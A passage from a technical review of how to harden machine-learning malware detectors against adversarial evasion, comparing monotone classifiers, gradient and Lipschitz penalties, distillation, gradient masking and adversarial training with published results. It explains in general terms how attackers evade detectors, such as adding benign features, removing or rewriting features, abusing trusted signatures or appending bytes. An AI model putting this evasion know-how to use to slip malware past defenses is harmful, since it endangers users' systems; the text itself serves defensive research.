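Part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for a given set of features. Suppose a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, plus some of its own. A monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it either misses the malware or raises a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this conflict affects 32 percent of the malware in their data when the detector uses the 10,000 most informative features. The share falls to 14 percent with 100,000 features and 3 percent with all features, because the more features the detector uses, the less likely a benign app is to have all those of a malicious one.

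The size of the loss varies widely. The table's results for MalConv come from Fleshman and colleagues, those for Windows decision trees from Incer and colleagues, and those for Google Play from Herzog and colleagues.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, Windows files | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Decision trees, Windows files | Detection at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
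| Network of Grosse and colleagues, Google Play apps | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Decision trees, Google Play apps | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |

MalConv's modest drop in accuracy came almost entirely from missed malware. The share of malware it missed rose from 2.8 to 11.2 percent, while its precision barely changed. Fleshman and colleagues consider this trade acceptable because vendors generally prefer missed malware to false alarms.

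For the Windows decision trees, the gap of about 13 percentage points combines two effects, because the monotone version had to obey the constraint and also used only about half of the 200,000 features. Incer and colleagues attribute the whole gap to making the classifier secure, but their comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

The Google Play test was harder than the others. Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results from July 2022 to December 2024. All the F1 scores were low, and the fully non-negative network did worst. This is hard to reconcile with Kouzemtchenko's result on DREBIN, where the same constraint on a similar network reduced performance only slightly. The Google Play network had far fewer features and had to classify apps newer than most of its training data, and either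 difference could have contributed.

Incer and colleagues reduce the loss by running two detectors side by side and flagging a program if either one does. In one such pair, the monotone detector caught 56 percent of the malware and the ordinary one caught 69 percent. Together they caught 73 percent, at a false positive rate of about 1 percent. An attacker who can only add features can't evade the monotone detector, so the 56 percent it caught would still be detected. Only the other 17 percent, which the ordinary detector alone caught, could be modified to evade the pair.

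Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender anti-virus service in late 2018, after reading the work of Incer and colleagues. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds and combines their verdicts. The company reports that one of the monotone models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is the vendor's own figure, but it suggests that some real malware carries enough benign content to mislead an ordinary classifier.

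Herzog and colleagues take a different approach with a network called MalSets. An ordinary network adds up the weights of all the features that are present, so benign features can cancel suspicious ones. MalSets processes each feature separately, producing 200 numbers per feature, and keeps only the largest value in each position across all features. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, as with MalConv's filters, so only the final layer's weights need to be non-negative.

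MalSets also encodes the text of each feature with a general-purpose language encoder, so it can use features that were absent from training. In the Google Play data, 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period were new. MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4 percent, and none of the five add-only attacks evaded it. Without the constraint on the final layer, F1 was 48.1 percent, but the white-box attack had an evasion rate of 96.5 percent. The guarantee therefore still lowers F1 by about a fifth, even though MalSets does slightly better than the unprotected network of Grosse and colleagues. So far, the evidence comes from a single dataset.

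Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector is equivalent to some transformation of the features followed by a monotone classifier. So if an accurate and robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one does too. But the proof constructs the transformation from the robust detector's own scores, so it does not show how to find such a detector.

### Attackers who remove or rewrite features

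Non-negative weights do not guarantee protection against attacks that remove features. Removing a feature can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and a program may be above the threshold only because of one large positive weight. On Windows files, Stokes and colleagues found removing features more effective than adding them, even against ordinary networks. Both Fleshman and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues restrict their claims to add-only attacks. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to use more difficult methods is valuable in itself.

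How much harder these methods are to use depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing a library function from a program requires its source code, which the malware's author has but someone who rents ready-made malware may not. Packing can hide many features at once, a problem that Fleshman and colleagues leave to dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone networks to the resulting logs, so that adding benign-looking activity to a log can't lower the probability that the program is malicious. This still doesn't address a program that leaves out its suspicious actions while under observation.

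Assumptions about what attackers can't do may also be wrong. Incer and colleagues assume that a malware author can't obtain a trusted signature, and they limit the feature to well-known signers with a clean record. Microsoft reports that several malware families, including the ransomware LockerGoga, carried valid signatures from trusted authorities, often because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. If an attacker obtained a signature that the detector trusts, the corresponding feature would fall from 1 to 0 and the guarantee would no longer hold. Microsoft's monotone models avoid this by ignoring signatures, but they lose a useful sign that a program is benign.

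The guarantee can also cover some rewriting. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function. One count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone classifier that uses only the sum is unaffected. Gimenez and colleagues built a network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations. Its first layer is linear, and training pushes that layer to produce non-negative outputs for the feature changes seen in example attacks. The layers above it are monotone.

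If the list of possible changes is finite and complete, and the first layer satisfies this condition for all of them, no sequence of these changes can evade ERDALT. In practice, the network learned from 1,033 altered programs. On EMBER features it resisted the eight attacks in 96.0 percent of cases, compared with 71.5 percent for the monotone network without the extra layer. Its AUC was 93.0 percent, slightly above the ordinary network's 91.6 percent. The attacks succeeded in the other 4 percent of cases, so the learned version falls short of the theorem's guarantee. There is also no guarantee against kinds of rewriting absent from the examples.

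## Can training penalise the network's sensitivity directly?

Training can penalise sensitivity directly, but few researchers have published tests of such penalties on malware detectors. There is more evidence on distillation, which also shrinks a network's gradients. Distillation seemed to protect an Android malware detector almost completely, but mainly because it hid useful gradients from the attacker.

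### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

Weight decay affects the input gradient only through the weights. An input-gradient penalty adds the gradient's size to the training loss, which becomes

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²,

where ∇ℓ(x) holds the derivatives with respect to the input features and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each training step then takes two backward passes:

1. Compute the loss for an app.
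2. Work backward through the network to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every input feature.
3. Add λ times the sum of the squared derivatives to the loss.
4. Work backward again, this time through the calculation in step 2 as well, to find how each weight affects the new total. Then adjust the weights.

Ordinary training needs only one backward pass, so the penalty makes training slower.

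The penalty directly controls the gradient only at the training samples, but this kind of control can carry over to new samples of the same kind. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) trained handwritten-digit networks in pairs and penalised the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, which takes the same two passes. Training for perpendicular gradients reduced the average cosine from 0.209 to 0.002 on the training digits, and it was also 0.002 on new digits.

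The effect did not carry over to large changes. Adam and colleagues trained other pairs of networks to have gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions, so that a small step that fools one network should make the other more confident. Yet 44 to 49 percent of the altered digits that fooled one network also fooled the other, compared with 27 to 31 percent for pairs trained without the penalty. The attack allowed unusually large changes to each pixel, and they suggest it may have moved the digits past the region where the second network's confidence was rising. They also note that the gradients never became exactly opposite.

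Training can also lower an input-gradient penalty without making the detector harder to evade. For a linear detector with the logarithmic loss, the gradient of the loss on a malicious app is the weight vector multiplied by −1/(1 + e^f(x)). Training can shrink that product by reducing the weights or by making the detector more confident. Doubling the weights and the constant of detector A raises the malicious app's score from 2.8 to 5.6. The derivative of the loss with respect to the attacker's most useful feature then falls from 0.17 to 0.02, but adding that one feature still evades detection.

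A Jacobian penalty avoids this by using the derivatives of the raw output scores z_i instead of the loss:

λ · Σ_i Σ_j (∂z_i/∂x_j)².

Doubling the weights of a linear detector quadruples this penalty. Training can still lower it by shrinking all the scores together, which doesn't help against evasion, but this also makes the answers less confident, which tends to raise the ordinary loss. Computing the penalty takes a backward pass for each output score, which is little compute for a malware detector with one or two outputs. If there are two, the verdict depends only on z₁ − z₀, so it is better to penalise the derivatives of that difference. Otherwise the penalty also discourages features that raise both scores equally, which don't help an attacker.

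### What a derivative misses in a binary feature

Both penalties cover the features an app lacks, which are the ones an add-only attacker exploits. But they penalise the derivative, and a small derivative doesn't guarantee that flipping a feature from 0 to 1 has a small effect.

Suppose a hidden neuron outputs s(10x_j − 5), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped function that saturates, or levels off, at both ends. Its output has a weight of −4 in the malware score. For an app without feature j (x_j = 0), the neuron outputs 0.007 and the derivative of the score with respect to x_j is only −0.27. Adding the feature (x_j = 1) raises the output to 0.993 and lowers the score by 3.9.

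Training on apps that have the feature doesn't reveal the problem, because the neuron is just as flat at x_j = 1. It is steep only around x_j = 0.5, where there are no apps. A gradient penalty can even make evasion slightly easier. If training changes the neuron to s(20x_j − 10), the derivative shrinks to −0.004, which reduces the penalty, but adding the feature now lowers the score by 4.0.

A single ReLU neuron doesn't saturate at the top, but the difference between two can. For example, max(0, 10x_j − 4.5) − max(0, 10x_j − 5.5) is 0 without the feature and 1 with it, and its derivative is zero in both cases. Steep neurons need large weights, so adding weight decay would discourage them. It is unclear how often training on real malware data would produce them.

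A defender could instead penalise the actual change in score when a feature flips. Testing each flip requires another run through the network, so checking all 545,333 DREBIN features for every training app would be impractical. The defender would have to sample the flips or choose those an attacker is most likely to use.

### Limits on each layer

Limiting the spectral norm of each layer bounds the effect of any change, including a full flip, because the product of these norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, describe three ways to impose the limits:

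- A penalty, (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F², pushes every stretching factor of the weight matrix W toward 1. In practice training only gets close, so there is no strict guarantee.
- The network computes its weights from unrestricted parameters by a formula that enforces the limit, for example by dividing each matrix by its spectral norm.
- The optimizer moves the weights only within the set of matrices that satisfy the limit.

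If every layer's norm is at most 1, flipping a single feature can't change any raw score by more than 1. The norm limit rules out the S-shaped neurons above, because at x_j = 0.5 the first changes the score at a rate of 10 and the steeper one at a rate of 20. A gradient penalty overlooks this steepness.

The limits also yield a guarantee that takes only one run through the network to compute. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant for L2 distances, no change smaller than

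(z₁ − z₀) / (√2 · L)

can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Flipping 20 features is a change of √20, so with L = 1 the gap between the two scores must exceed about 6.3. A network with limited layers doesn't produce such gaps automatically. Brau and colleagues warn that ordinary training can leave the guarantees correct but close to zero, and they recommend a loss that penalises any gap below a chosen target. They illustrate the difference with one photograph. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. A network with limited layers was guaranteed to withstand changes up to about 0.24.

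Limiting sensitivity may make a malware classifier fit the data much worse. If adding one feature can move a score by at most 1, the network can't rely heavily on a single telling permission or function call. Many DREBIN apps also lie too close together for any L2 guarantee against 20 feature flips. Part of this loss of fit comes from the architecture, however. Huster and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks with a sensitivity limit on each layer can't represent even |x| unless the limit is loosened. According to Brau and colleagues, residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove this obstacle. With a single output, such networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region.

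Errors in computing the norms can invalidate the guarantee. The usual power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and makes the network look smoother than it is. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that one published method has flaws. The method's program certified a digit classifier on 98.42 percent of test images against changes of up to 1.58, although changes within that limit did fool the classifier.

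Detectors that read raw bytes raise further difficulties. Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks. One recent method for text guarantees that a verdict will not change if an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces up to a certain number of symbols. Counting edits suits bytes better than measuring L2 distance, but appending thousands of bytes counts as thousands of edits.

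### Distillation on Android apps

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a defense that smooths the network's output without adding a penalty. It changes the softmax function by dividing the raw scores by a temperature T:

F₁ = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T)).

A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer to 50 percent. The defender trains one network and records the probabilities it gives to the training apps at a high temperature. The defender then uses these probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. An app that was borderline for the first network might get the label "60 percent malicious" instead of "malicious".

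Differentiating the formula shows how temperature affects sensitivity:

∂F₁/∂x_j = (1/T) · F₀ · F₁ · (∂z₁/∂x_j − ∂z₀/∂x_j).

Since F₀ · F₁ is never more than 1/4, the derivative is at most 1/(4T) times the expression in the last brackets, or one-fortieth of it at T = 10. But for a given app, the factor in front of the brackets is the same for every feature, so the ranking of the features doesn't change, and neither does the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. As with halving every weight, the shrinkage alone gives no protection. A distilled network is harder to evade only if training on the softer labels gives it different raw scores.

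Grosse and colleagues tested distillation on DREBIN with their standard network and add-only attack, again limited to 20 features. They used a temperature of 10 because higher temperatures made the network much less accurate. Undefended networks had evasion rates of roughly 63 to 69 percent, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. Distillation lowered the rate to 38.5 percent in the best case. The defense was much weaker than on images, where the researchers cite a rate of around 5 percent after distillation.

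The distilled networks also missed considerably more malware when they were not under attack. When the training batches were half malware and half benign apps, the false positive rate rose from 4 to 6.4 percent. Stokes and colleagues found distillation less effective than an ensemble on Windows files.

Successful attacks on the distilled networks added 14 to 16 features on average, compared with about 15 for the undefended network. This casts doubt on the smoothing explanation, because attacks should need more changes to succeed against a less sensitive network. The comparison isn't conclusive, since it leaves out apps that would have needed more than 20 additions. But the attack could also have failed more often because its gradients had become less informative, which would fit this result.

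### When small gradients only hide the weakness

Gradient masking means that a defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three forms: gradients that don't exist or are wrong, gradients that vary randomly, and gradients that vanish or explode.

Kouzemtchenko found masking when he repeated the distillation experiment on DREBIN. His distilled networks stayed accurate at temperatures as high as 100, and the direct attack appears to have evaded them only 3.4 to 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.7 percent without the defense. But a network distilled at a temperature of 100 misclassified 95.3 percent of the altered apps he had created with the undefended network. The distilled network was therefore about as easy to fool as the undefended one, provided the attacker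 computed the changes on the undefended network.

The softmax formula may explain this. To assign a 95 percent probability of malware at T = 100, a network needs a gap of about 294 between its raw scores. Defenders usually reset the temperature to 1 after training, which lowers the probability of "benign" to about 10^(−128). Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability and all its derivatives to zero, so the greedy attack finds no feature with a positive derivative and stops. Kouzemtchenko doesn't say whether this happened in his experiment, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) names a saturated softmax as a typical source of masking. As with MalConv's rounded scores, an attacker can avoid this problem by differentiating the raw scores.

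A penalty on the gradient or the Jacobian could mask gradients in the same way. The S-shaped neuron has almost no derivative for the attacker to follow, but the attacker can still find a feature's effect by adding it and reading the new score. An attacker wouldn't need to try every feature. All the attacks by Grosse and colleagues together used only 89 different manifest features.

Adam and colleagues warn that small Jacobians can create a false sense of security against simple attacks. An attack that moves the input by ε times the gradient lowers the score, to a first approximation, by ε times the squared length of the gradient. If training cuts the gradient to a tenth of its length, the same attack takes a step one-tenth as long and has one-hundredth of the effect. It may then fail only because ε is too small, which the attacker can easily correct. Adam and colleagues therefore advise researchers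 to report the size of the gradient along with the attack's settings and results.

Small gradients can also reflect real robustness. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues trained pairs of digit networks to have gradients of different sizes. In the most unequal pair, one network's gradients were 70 times as large as the other's. Of the altered digits made on the large-gradient network, 14 percent fooled the small-gradient network, while 77 percent of those made on the small-gradient network fooled the large-gradient one. Unlike Kouzemtchenko's distilled network, the small-gradient network thus resisted most of the attacks prepared on another network. Part of the gap may arise because attacks prepared on networks with large gradients transfer poorly, as Demontis and colleagues found for weakly regularized models.

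Several checks can expose masking:

- Altered samples prepared on another model should not be more successful than a direct attack. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists this check and the next two. Kouzemtchenko's distilled network failed this one.
- An attack in many small steps should do better than one in a single step. For binary features, the equivalent is to recompute the gradient after each flip rather than rank the features once.
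- An attack with an unlimited budget should nearly always succeed. Add-only attacks on non-negative networks are an exception.
- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021).
- A plot of the loss around a sample should look smooth. In the case of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, it was full of spikes that would trap an attack based on gradients.

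*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises such tests for mostly giving yes-or-no answers and proposes measuring the degree of masking instead.

A badly adapted attack can make a malware detector look robust even when its gradients are sound. Many attacks first compute fractional changes and then round each feature to 0 or 1. If an attack raises several features from 0 to 0.3 and rounds at 0.5, rounding erases those changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured this effect on Android apps. CW, a strong attack designed for images, succeeded against an undefended network in 49.45 percent of cases with the best of the older rounding methods and in every case with the paper's own method.

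### Few tests on malware detectors

The eight Android detectors that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi evaluated include adversarially trained networks and networks with an added detector for altered apps, but none is described as using a gradient, Jacobian or Lipschitz penalty. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, calls adversarial training one of the few defenses that have consistently shown robustness in experiments. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers images, text and audio circuits, but not malware. Whether the penalties would work on malware must therefore be inferred largely from other fields.

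The closest test is in *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), from the security company CrowdStrike. It describes a penalty against attacks that append text to Windows programs. The appended text never runs, but it changes features such as the file's size. In a 2019 evasion contest, the winner got every malicious file past the detectors by appending or inserting text.

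For each training file, CrowdStrike created a twin by appending random text, then extracted the EMBER features of both. If h(x) is the vector of hidden-layer outputs for the original and h(x′) the vector for its twin, the penalty grows with the size of h(x) − h(x′). Training therefore pushes the network to process the two files alike. The penalty measures the effect of a complete, realistic change, so it avoids the problem with derivatives of binary features, but it covers only the kind of change used to create the twins. Adversarial regularization goes further by penalising the most harmful change an attack can find.

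CrowdStrike reports that penalty strengths of around 0.01 or 0.001 worked well, while stronger penalties made the model less effective. The company also modified detected malware with random text and reports that, at every strength tested, the regularized models caught significantly more of the modified malware than the baseline did. It presents these results in charts and gives no evasion rates in the text. The models used public data, and CrowdStrike says the results have no bearing on its products.

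The test was also easy, because the attacker appended random text rather than text chosen using the gradient. CrowdStrike expects the penalty to work against other additions, such as unused sections and imported functions that the program never calls. It tried some of these, but the feature extraction software failed to read the altered files.

The penalty may share a weakness with Kouzemtchenko's N1 and N2 penalties. Training can shrink the hidden outputs, which also shrinks the difference between the twins, and compensate with larger weights in the next layer. CrowdStrike's finding that the regularized network had smaller differences between twins is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The network's higher detection rate on altered malware is better evidence, because this rescaling would not change the detection rate.

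## What does weight regularization add to adversarial training?

In theory, weight regularization can protect a detector where adversarial training doesn't, because the penalty acts on every weight, including those the training attack never exploits. The best-known malware experiments vary one method or the other, so they can't show whether this happens in practice. The two methods also overlap, since for a linear detector, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a weight penalty inside the loss.

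### Training on the worst case

The simplest form of adversarial training attacks the training malware once and adds the altered samples to the training data with their true labels. The min-max form repeats the attack throughout training, so the altered samples always suit the current weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, state its objective as

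min_θ average of [ L(x, y) + max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(x′, y) ],

where L is the loss, y is the true label, θ stands for the network's weights, and S(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker could produce. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training programs.
2. Attack them using the current weights, looking for altered versions with as high a loss as possible.
3. Add the loss on the altered versions to the loss on the originals.
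4. Adjust the weights to lower the total.

Step 2 only approximates the maximum. An attacker who may add 20 out of 10,000 features has more than 10^61 combinations to choose from, and training can try only a few per program. In their survey, Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is only as effective as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack. They also report that Windows detectors hardened against one attack may fail against others. A weight penalty needs no simulated attack, so it doesn't have this particular weakness.

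### A penalty inside the loss

For a linear detector, the maximum loss has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with y = 1 for malware and y = −1 for benign programs, and let the loss be ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). The attacker may add to x any δ whose p-norm is at most ε.

1. The change turns y·f(x) into y·f(x) + y·w·δ.
2. The loss rises as this number falls, so the worst δ makes y·w·δ as small as possible.
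3. The smallest possible value is −ε·‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights.

The worst-case loss is therefore

ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x) + ε·‖w‖_q)).

Minimising this formula gives the same result as training against a perfect attacker, without simulating any attack.

An ordinary penalty adds λ·‖w‖_q to the loss from outside, so it pulls on the weights with the same force however well the detector does. In the formula above, the pull depends on the sample. Differentiating with respect to ‖w‖_q gives

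ε / (1 + e^(y·f(x) − ε·‖w‖_q)).

Suppose ε·‖w‖_q is 1. For a malicious app with a score of 1, the penalty then has a strength of ε/2, because the worst change would bring the app exactly to the threshold. For an app with a score of 8, the penalty is about 550 times weaker. The penalty is weak for samples that are already safe, so training can concentrate on those an attacker could still push across the boundary.

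When the attacker can change every feature slightly, the corresponding ordinary penalty is L1 weight decay. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared L1 weight decay with adversarial training and found the penalty too pessimistic. One reason is that it keeps shrinking the weights after every sample has a comfortable margin.

Weight decay also limits the absolute size of the weights, whereas adversarial training limits their size only relative to the scores. If every training sample stays on the correct side of the threshold even after the worst change, doubling the weights and the constant b lowers every loss, just as in ordinary training.

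Adversarial training and weight decay also differ in malware detection because attackers have no reason to alter benign programs. If training perturbs only the malware, the term ε·‖w‖_q appears only in the losses of malicious samples, which are a small minority in DREBIN, whereas the weight decay penalty does not depend on a sample's class.

### From norms to flips

With binary features and a budget of k flips, no norm describes the attacker exactly. Flipping feature j lowers a malicious app's score by −w_j if the app lacks the feature and by w_j if the app has it. Let H_k(x) be the sum of the k largest of these reductions, leaving out any that are negative. The worst-case loss for the app is then

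ln(1 + e^(−f(x) + H_k(x))).

An add-only attack can use only the features that the app lacks, so H_k differs from app to app. The difference is small in DREBIN, where every app lacks nearly all the features.

Detectors A and B, the examples used for bounded weights, show how this loss differs from an L2 penalty. Both give the malicious app a score of 2.8, but A relies on one large weight, while B spreads the same total evenly over five features. With a budget of one added feature, the figures are:

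| Detector | Sum of the five squared weights | Loss before the attack | Loss after one addition | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.16 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| A with all weights halved | 2.29 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| B | 2.89 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The halved version of A has the lowest L2 penalty, but malware can still evade it by adding one feature. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the attack, which is much lower for B. Ordinary L2-regularized training minimizes the loss before the attack together with the penalty. It might also produce B, but its objective doesn't measure the effect of adding a single feature.

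Some penalties designed for malware are close to H_k. If no weight exceeds u in absolute value, H_k is at most k·u, so the weight bounds in Sec-SVM give some protection for any budget k. If the attacker can add any number of features, H_k becomes the sum of all negative weights on features that the app lacks. In a one-layer detector, this sum is nearly Kouzemtchenko's N1 penalty, placed inside the loss.

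A network with hidden layers has no such formula, because the effect of one flip depends on the others. Adversarial training therefore relies on simulated attacks and is only approximately equivalent to a weight penalty.

### Small changes against an unknown attacker

When changes to a sample are small, the worst one raises the loss approximately in proportion to the dual norm of the input gradient. Training on slightly altered samples is therefore close to adding a penalty on that norm, not on its square. Li and colleagues call this training "adversarial regularization". They propose it for defenders who don't know which changes an attacker can make, and who therefore alter features slightly without checking whether a working program could have the altered features.

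They developed the method for a challenge that MIT Lincoln Laboratory organized for the AICS'2019 workshop. The organizers supplied 12,536 Windows malware files for training and 3,133 for testing, with 106,428 features based on single operating system calls and sequences of two or three calls. They replaced the names of the calls with numbers and altered some of the test files without telling the teams which ones or how. According to the organizers, more than 300 participants attempted the task.

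*Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition entry that combined ten networks in an ensemble. All ten used adversarial regularization and reduced every feature to 0 or 1, and four also used an autoencoder. The entry later won with a score of 73.60 percent, the harmonic mean of its F1 scores on unaltered and altered files.

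After the organizers released the true labels, the team measured what each component contributed. The table gives the F1 score on altered files, averaged over the classes:

| Network | F1 on altered files |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 35.00% |
| With adversarial regularization | 49.87% |
| Starting each training attack from a randomly altered file | 56.22% |
| Also repeating files from rare classes | 58.93% |
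| Also reducing features to 0 or 1 | 59.87% |
| Ensemble of five such networks | 62.95% |

Adversarial regularization produced the largest single gain, about 15 points. Li and colleagues credit it with almost 24 points by comparing the undefended network with the fourth row, but that figure includes the effects of the random starting points and the repeated files. F1 on unaltered files fell by only about one point.

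The result is weaker evidence about evasion than the challenge's title suggests. Every file was malware, and the task was to classify each one as a virus, worm, trojan, packed malware or adware. An altered worm misclassified as a trojan counts as an error, but a product using the same network would still block it. The team also did not vary weight decay, so the result concerns a penalty on sensitivity rather than on weights.

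### Dense and sparse attacks on Android apps

The same team tested evasion directly on DREBIN. They could download 54,829 of the benign apps again, and removed the 12,496 that current anti-virus scanners flagged. That left 42,333 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, described by the 10,000 most frequent features. Each network had two hidden layers of 160 neurons.

They then attacked 800 malicious test apps with full knowledge of each network. The FGSM, L2 and L-infinity attacks use the gradient to change many features at once, then round the values to 0 or 1. The Grosse and BCA attacks add one feature at a time, and the L1 attack adds or removes one at a time. These last three run for up to a preset number of steps, which the paper doesn't give. In the mimicry attack, the attacker imitates ten benign apps and keeps the most successful imitation.

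The table shows the percentage of the 800 apps that each network still detected. The autoencoder is a network trained to restore the original features of an altered app, and the classifier takes the autoencoder's internal representation as input. The ensemble combines five networks that use both adversarial training and the autoencoder.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial regularization | Full adversarial training | Autoencoder | Training and autoencoder | Ensemble |
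|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| FGSM | 0.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| L2 | 3.0 | 82.1 | 93.6 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.0 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 35.4 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Grosse | 0.0 | 16.6 | 60.8 | 35.5 | 81.1 | 91.8 |
| BCA | 0.0 | 16.6 | 61.1 | 35.4 | 81.5 | 91.8 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| Mimicry | 11.6 | 14.9 | 68.3 | 40.9 | 69.1 | 79.8 |

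Adversarial regularization resisted attacks that change many features together but mostly failed against attacks that flip one feature at a time. To see why, suppose a linear detector has 10,000 features, the absolute values of its weights add up to 100, and one weight is −3. After training against a shift of 0.02 in every feature, such a shift can lower the score by at most 0.02 × 100 = 2, so an app with a score of 2.8 seems safe. The weight of −3 contributes only 0.06 to that total, so training does little to shrink it. An attacker who adds that one feature lowers the score by 3 and evades detection.

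In a network, the gradient can also change before a flip is complete. Li and colleagues show that an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the largest gradient within the attacker's reach. Training on tiny changes may never reveal that largest gradient.

The size of the training changes can't be the whole explanation. Full adversarial training used steps large enough to flip any feature, yet it still let through about 39 percent of the apps in the Grosse and BCA attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which used the Adam optimizer and changed many features at once. In a linear detector, adding every harmful feature does at least as much damage as adding a few, so a detector that resists this dense attack would also resist sparser ones. A network can instead learn to recognise the dense attack, for instance by flagging apps with an implausible number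 of features, and so miss attacks that add only a few.

Combining adversarial training with the autoencoder raised detection under the Grosse attack from 60.8 to 81.1 percent, and the ensemble raised it to 91.8 percent. Against the L-infinity attack, however, the ensemble detected only 73.6 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for full adversarial training alone. Adding a second defense can weaken the first, so a vendor can't assume that the benefits of weight regularization and adversarial training will add up.

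Some of these gains come from flagging more apps as malware, including benign ones. Full adversarial training raised the false positive rate from 0.32 percent (about 27 of the roughly 8,500 benign test apps) to 1.78 percent (about 150), and the ensemble raised it to 2.46 percent (about 209). Raising the threshold until the false positive rates matched would let more altered malware through. Adversarial regularization had a false positive rate of only 0.19 percent, but it missed more unaltered malware than any other defense. Li and colleagues attribute this to its altering benign as well as malicious training apps.

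Li and colleagues note that one result also suggests gradient masking. Under BGA, which adds several features per step, the network with adversarial regularization detected 91.5 percent of the apps when the attacker knew its weights, but only 71.1 percent when the attacker prepared the changes on a substitute network. Its worst-case detection rate is therefore lower than 91.5 percent.

### What a weight penalty could contribute

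A weight penalty could help against attacks that add features missing from adversarial training. In the first layer, the gradient for the weight from feature j to neuron p is x_j multiplied by the error signal at that neuron, so the weight changes only when a sample contains the feature. If no original or altered training app contains it, the weight keeps its random starting value, and an attacker who later adds the feature may lower the malware score by chance. Weight decay shrinks such a weight throughout training. If each step removes 0.01 percent of the weight, 37 percent remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000.

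Rare features are similar, since their weights only occasionally receive a useful gradient. Adversarial training helps with the features that its attack adds, but these may be few, like the 89 used in the attacks by Grosse and colleagues. Weight decay would still act on the weights of all the others.

The penalty might also stop the network from memorising the training attack. On the AICS'2019 data, Li and colleagues found that the loss on altered test files began to rise after about 10 passes through the training data, while the loss on unaltered test files hardly changed until nearly 100. They concluded that the network had memorised the alterations it saw in training. Weight decay is an obvious remedy, but they didn't test it, and stopping training earlier might work just as well.

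A third possible benefit is that weight decay could help the training attack find altered samples. When the network is overconfident, the attack has almost no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues solve this by rescaling the gradient before each step, but rescaling doesn't work if the gradient has been rounded to zero. Weight decay would reduce the overconfidence itself by keeping the network's scores moderate.

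Bounded weights may complement adversarial regularization better than weight decay does. Adversarial regularization did worst against attacks that flip a few influential features, which bounds address in a linear detector. In a neural network, the later layers would need bounds too.

These benefits come with a loss of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training increased false alarms on the Android apps, and stronger weight decay lowered detection in the Windows experiment by Stokes and colleagues. In the linear formula, samples that an attacker can still push across the boundary already cause training to shrink the weights. An additional penalty shrinks them further, and the two together may leave the network unable to fit the data.

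### Studies that combine the two methods

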